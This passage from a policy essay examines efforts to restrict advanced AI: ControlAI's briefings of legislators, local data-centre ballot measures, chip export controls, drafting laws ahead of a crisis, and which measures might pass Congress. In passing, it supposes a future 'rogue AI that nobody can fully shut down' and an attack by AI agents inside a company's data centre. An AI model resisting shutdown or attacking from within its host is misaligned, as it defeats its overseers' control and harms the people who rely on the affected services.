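The non-profit ControlAI met legislators individually and, in Kingdon's terms, worked on the problem before promoting its proposal. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains that ControlAI first asked British legislators to recognise superintelligence as a threat, and argued for a prohibition only after they understood the problem.

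The campaign grew quickly, by ControlAI's own count. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), by founder Andrea Miotti, says the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 American congressional offices by March 2026. It also says that more than 110 British lawmakers had joined the group's coalition, and that the group's work had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 Canadian MPs and senators later backed a similar campaign there.

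ControlAI also wrote Sobel's bill and advised on the American one, as Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports. This is fairly strong evidence that the campaign affected what legislators proposed. Sobel could introduce the bill less than two months after the Hugging Face attack because ControlAI had spent more than a year finding supporters and preparing a text.

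*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the group's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight other British campaigns and concludes that further funding for ControlAI is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. But the comparison counts signatures, and a backbencher risks little by signing a statement. Legislators who agree to a meeting may also be unusually receptive, so ControlAI's results do not show how many minds the meetings changed.

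Randomized experiments avoid that problem, and their results are mixed. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two other state legislatures in which direct lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' support for bills. Advocates of AI restrictions might therefore gain more by showing legislators polls from their own districts than by explaining the technical risk again. This would have a limited effect in Britain, where a few ministers largely decide which bills get enough parliamentary time to pass.

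### Restrictions won for other reasons

A restriction can also pass because people want it for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The American export controls on AI chips exist because of military rivalry with China. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports* lists sponsors from both parties, including Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a Senate bill to tighten those controls. Senators referred the bill to the banking committee in April 2026, so even support from both parties has not made it quick to pass.

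Export controls on chips give officials experience in tracking them, and Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve America's position in negotiating a treaty. But they restrict only foreigners. An American company can still train a model of any size, and may find chips easier to buy if Nvidia can't sell them to China. Politicians who support the controls usually say that America must stay ahead, which is also the main argument against an American cap. If they win votes with that argument, they may later have to persuade the same voters of nearly the opposite.

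Data-centre votes rest on a different coalition. An early figure of 33 restrictive measures passed out of about 45 still circulates, for example in Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It is out of date. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the election tracker Ballotpedia's results for 41 contests on 3 November, of which 40 went in favour of limits. The side favouring limits had also won all six earlier votes that year. (Another tracker puts the number of restrictions approved in November at 44, presumably because it counts the measures differently.)

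Most of the 40 results were milder than a full ban. Voters approved 27 measures and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Of the 27, five were full bans and twelve were partial bans. Three in Maine were six-month moratoriums, and two in Illinois had no legal force.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that pollution, as well as electricity bills and noise, motivated many of the organisers. It also cites an opposition group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the companies got very little for their money.

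These voters can slow the growth of computing power, but their objections determine what the rules cover. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, the most common approach was to limit a site's electricity use, typically to 25 megawatts. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so a site just under the limit could run nearly 18,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, they could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 13 days. A town can therefore limit noise and demand on its power grid while still allowing a training run large enough for the Sanders-Casar bill to prohibit.

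The local limits may also help companies that already own data centres. According to National Law Review, existing sites will probably face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. Developers can also build elsewhere or pay for their own power. Anyone who joined the coalition to prevent superintelligence could then have few allies left.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to combine the two causes in an earlier bill. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* describes a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres that would last until Congress passed a law on AI safety. People worried about electricity and people worried about extinction could both support the moratorium, but they would probably disagree about when to lift it.

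The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, considers data-centre moratoriums blunt and reactive. Its *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) compares them with the political reaction to nuclear accidents, which it says contributed to decades of stagnation and higher emissions. The comparison may encourage people who want AI to stagnate, since American nuclear construction slowed sharply without a national ban. But rising costs and weaker electricity demand had already led utilities there to cancel dozens of reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. AI is still attracting enormous investment, so fear alone may not slow it as much.

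### Drafting laws before the next shock

Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, will take another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. It could be a rogue AI that nobody can fully shut down, or an attack that disables services people rely on. Willingness to act could then suddenly be 10 or 100 times greater, so he wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think carefully.

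The law that followed the Exxon Valdez spill supports his advice, because Congress had spent years working out the details and could act quickly once the politics changed. New York's response to Sandy Hook shows the danger of haste. A month after the shooting, the state banned gun magazines that held more than seven rounds, although manufacturers made no seven-round magazines for many common guns. Within weeks, legislators had to amend the law to allow ten-round magazines, but most owners could legally load only seven rounds into them. A federal judge struck down the seven-round limit that December.

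A rushed AI law could be cruder still. Wiblin expects that after a severe shock, most legislators in the debate will know much less about AI than those who work on it now, and that the public may be angry enough to want interference with AI companies for its own sake. He also expects campaigners to unite behind a simple message such as "ban superintelligence". A law would still have to define that term. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor might argue that this covers models already on sale. Press accounts of the bill as introduced describe a narrower test, which requires a system to surpass people.

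How far a hurried law intrudes on private life would probably depend on the kind of shock that prompted it. After an attack by agents inside a company's data centre, legislators would naturally regulate companies. If a lone attacker used an open-weight model to help design a pathogen, legislators would have a reason to regulate what people download and run at home. The civil-liberties objection would be far more accurate about such a law than about any bill before Congress in 2026.

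A law prepared before a crisis can still be harsh. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and the Justice Department could move so fast partly because it had wanted several of the powers for years, including some that Congress had refused in the 1990s. After a shock, legislators use whatever draft is ready, so people who want light controls have a strong reason to prepare one. Their draft could exempt home computers, allow quick appeals to a judge, and set the law to expire unless Congress voted to renew it. Few legislators are likely to think of such limits in the week after a disaster.

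### Which measures could pass

Wiblin thinks some measures could win 70, 80 or even 90 Senate votes without a further shock. His main example is protecting model weights (a model's parameters) from theft by the Chinese government. Other measures have attracted support from both parties but would be harder to get past Trump.

| Measure | Why legislators might support it | Main obstacle | Likely support in the new Congress |
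|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Stops China from stealing American technology | Cost and delay for developers | Probably enough to override a veto |
| Export controls on chips | Slows Chinese AI | Lost sales for chip-makers | Probably a majority from both parties |
| Incident reporting | Cheap, and informs Congress | Trump's dislike of binding rules | Possibly enough to override a veto |
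| Waiting periods | Amodei supports them | Fear of losing ground to China | Uncertain, and probably too little to override |
| Caps on training | Limit the danger directly | Effect on investment and growth | Small without another shock |
| Ban on superintelligence | Simple and easy to explain | Definition, and opposition from Trump | Small without another shock |

The last column combines Wiblin's impressions with the vote counts already discussed, and no one has tested it in a vote. The order of the measures matches their cost to American companies more closely than their intrusion on individuals, since all six would mainly affect businesses. The table omits a domestic chip register because the export bills lend it little support.

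Some popular measures could restrict AI development more than their supporters expect. Wiblin suggests a law requiring companies to secure their model weights before training more powerful models. If adequate security took a year to build, any company that was not ready could not train them for a year. The law might win votes from people who oppose a pause, but they could later object that its sponsors had misled them, and repeal it.

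The ban on superintelligence may also be easier to pass than a cap, although it sounds more extreme. A cap at 10²⁵ operations would immediately stop work at the leading companies, whereas a ban on a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist would barely affect them until they came close to building it. A senator could vote for the permanent ban in the Sanders-Casar bill and against the pause. But without the pause or some other limit on training, officials would have to recognise superintelligence before a company finished building it, and nobody has a reliable test for that.
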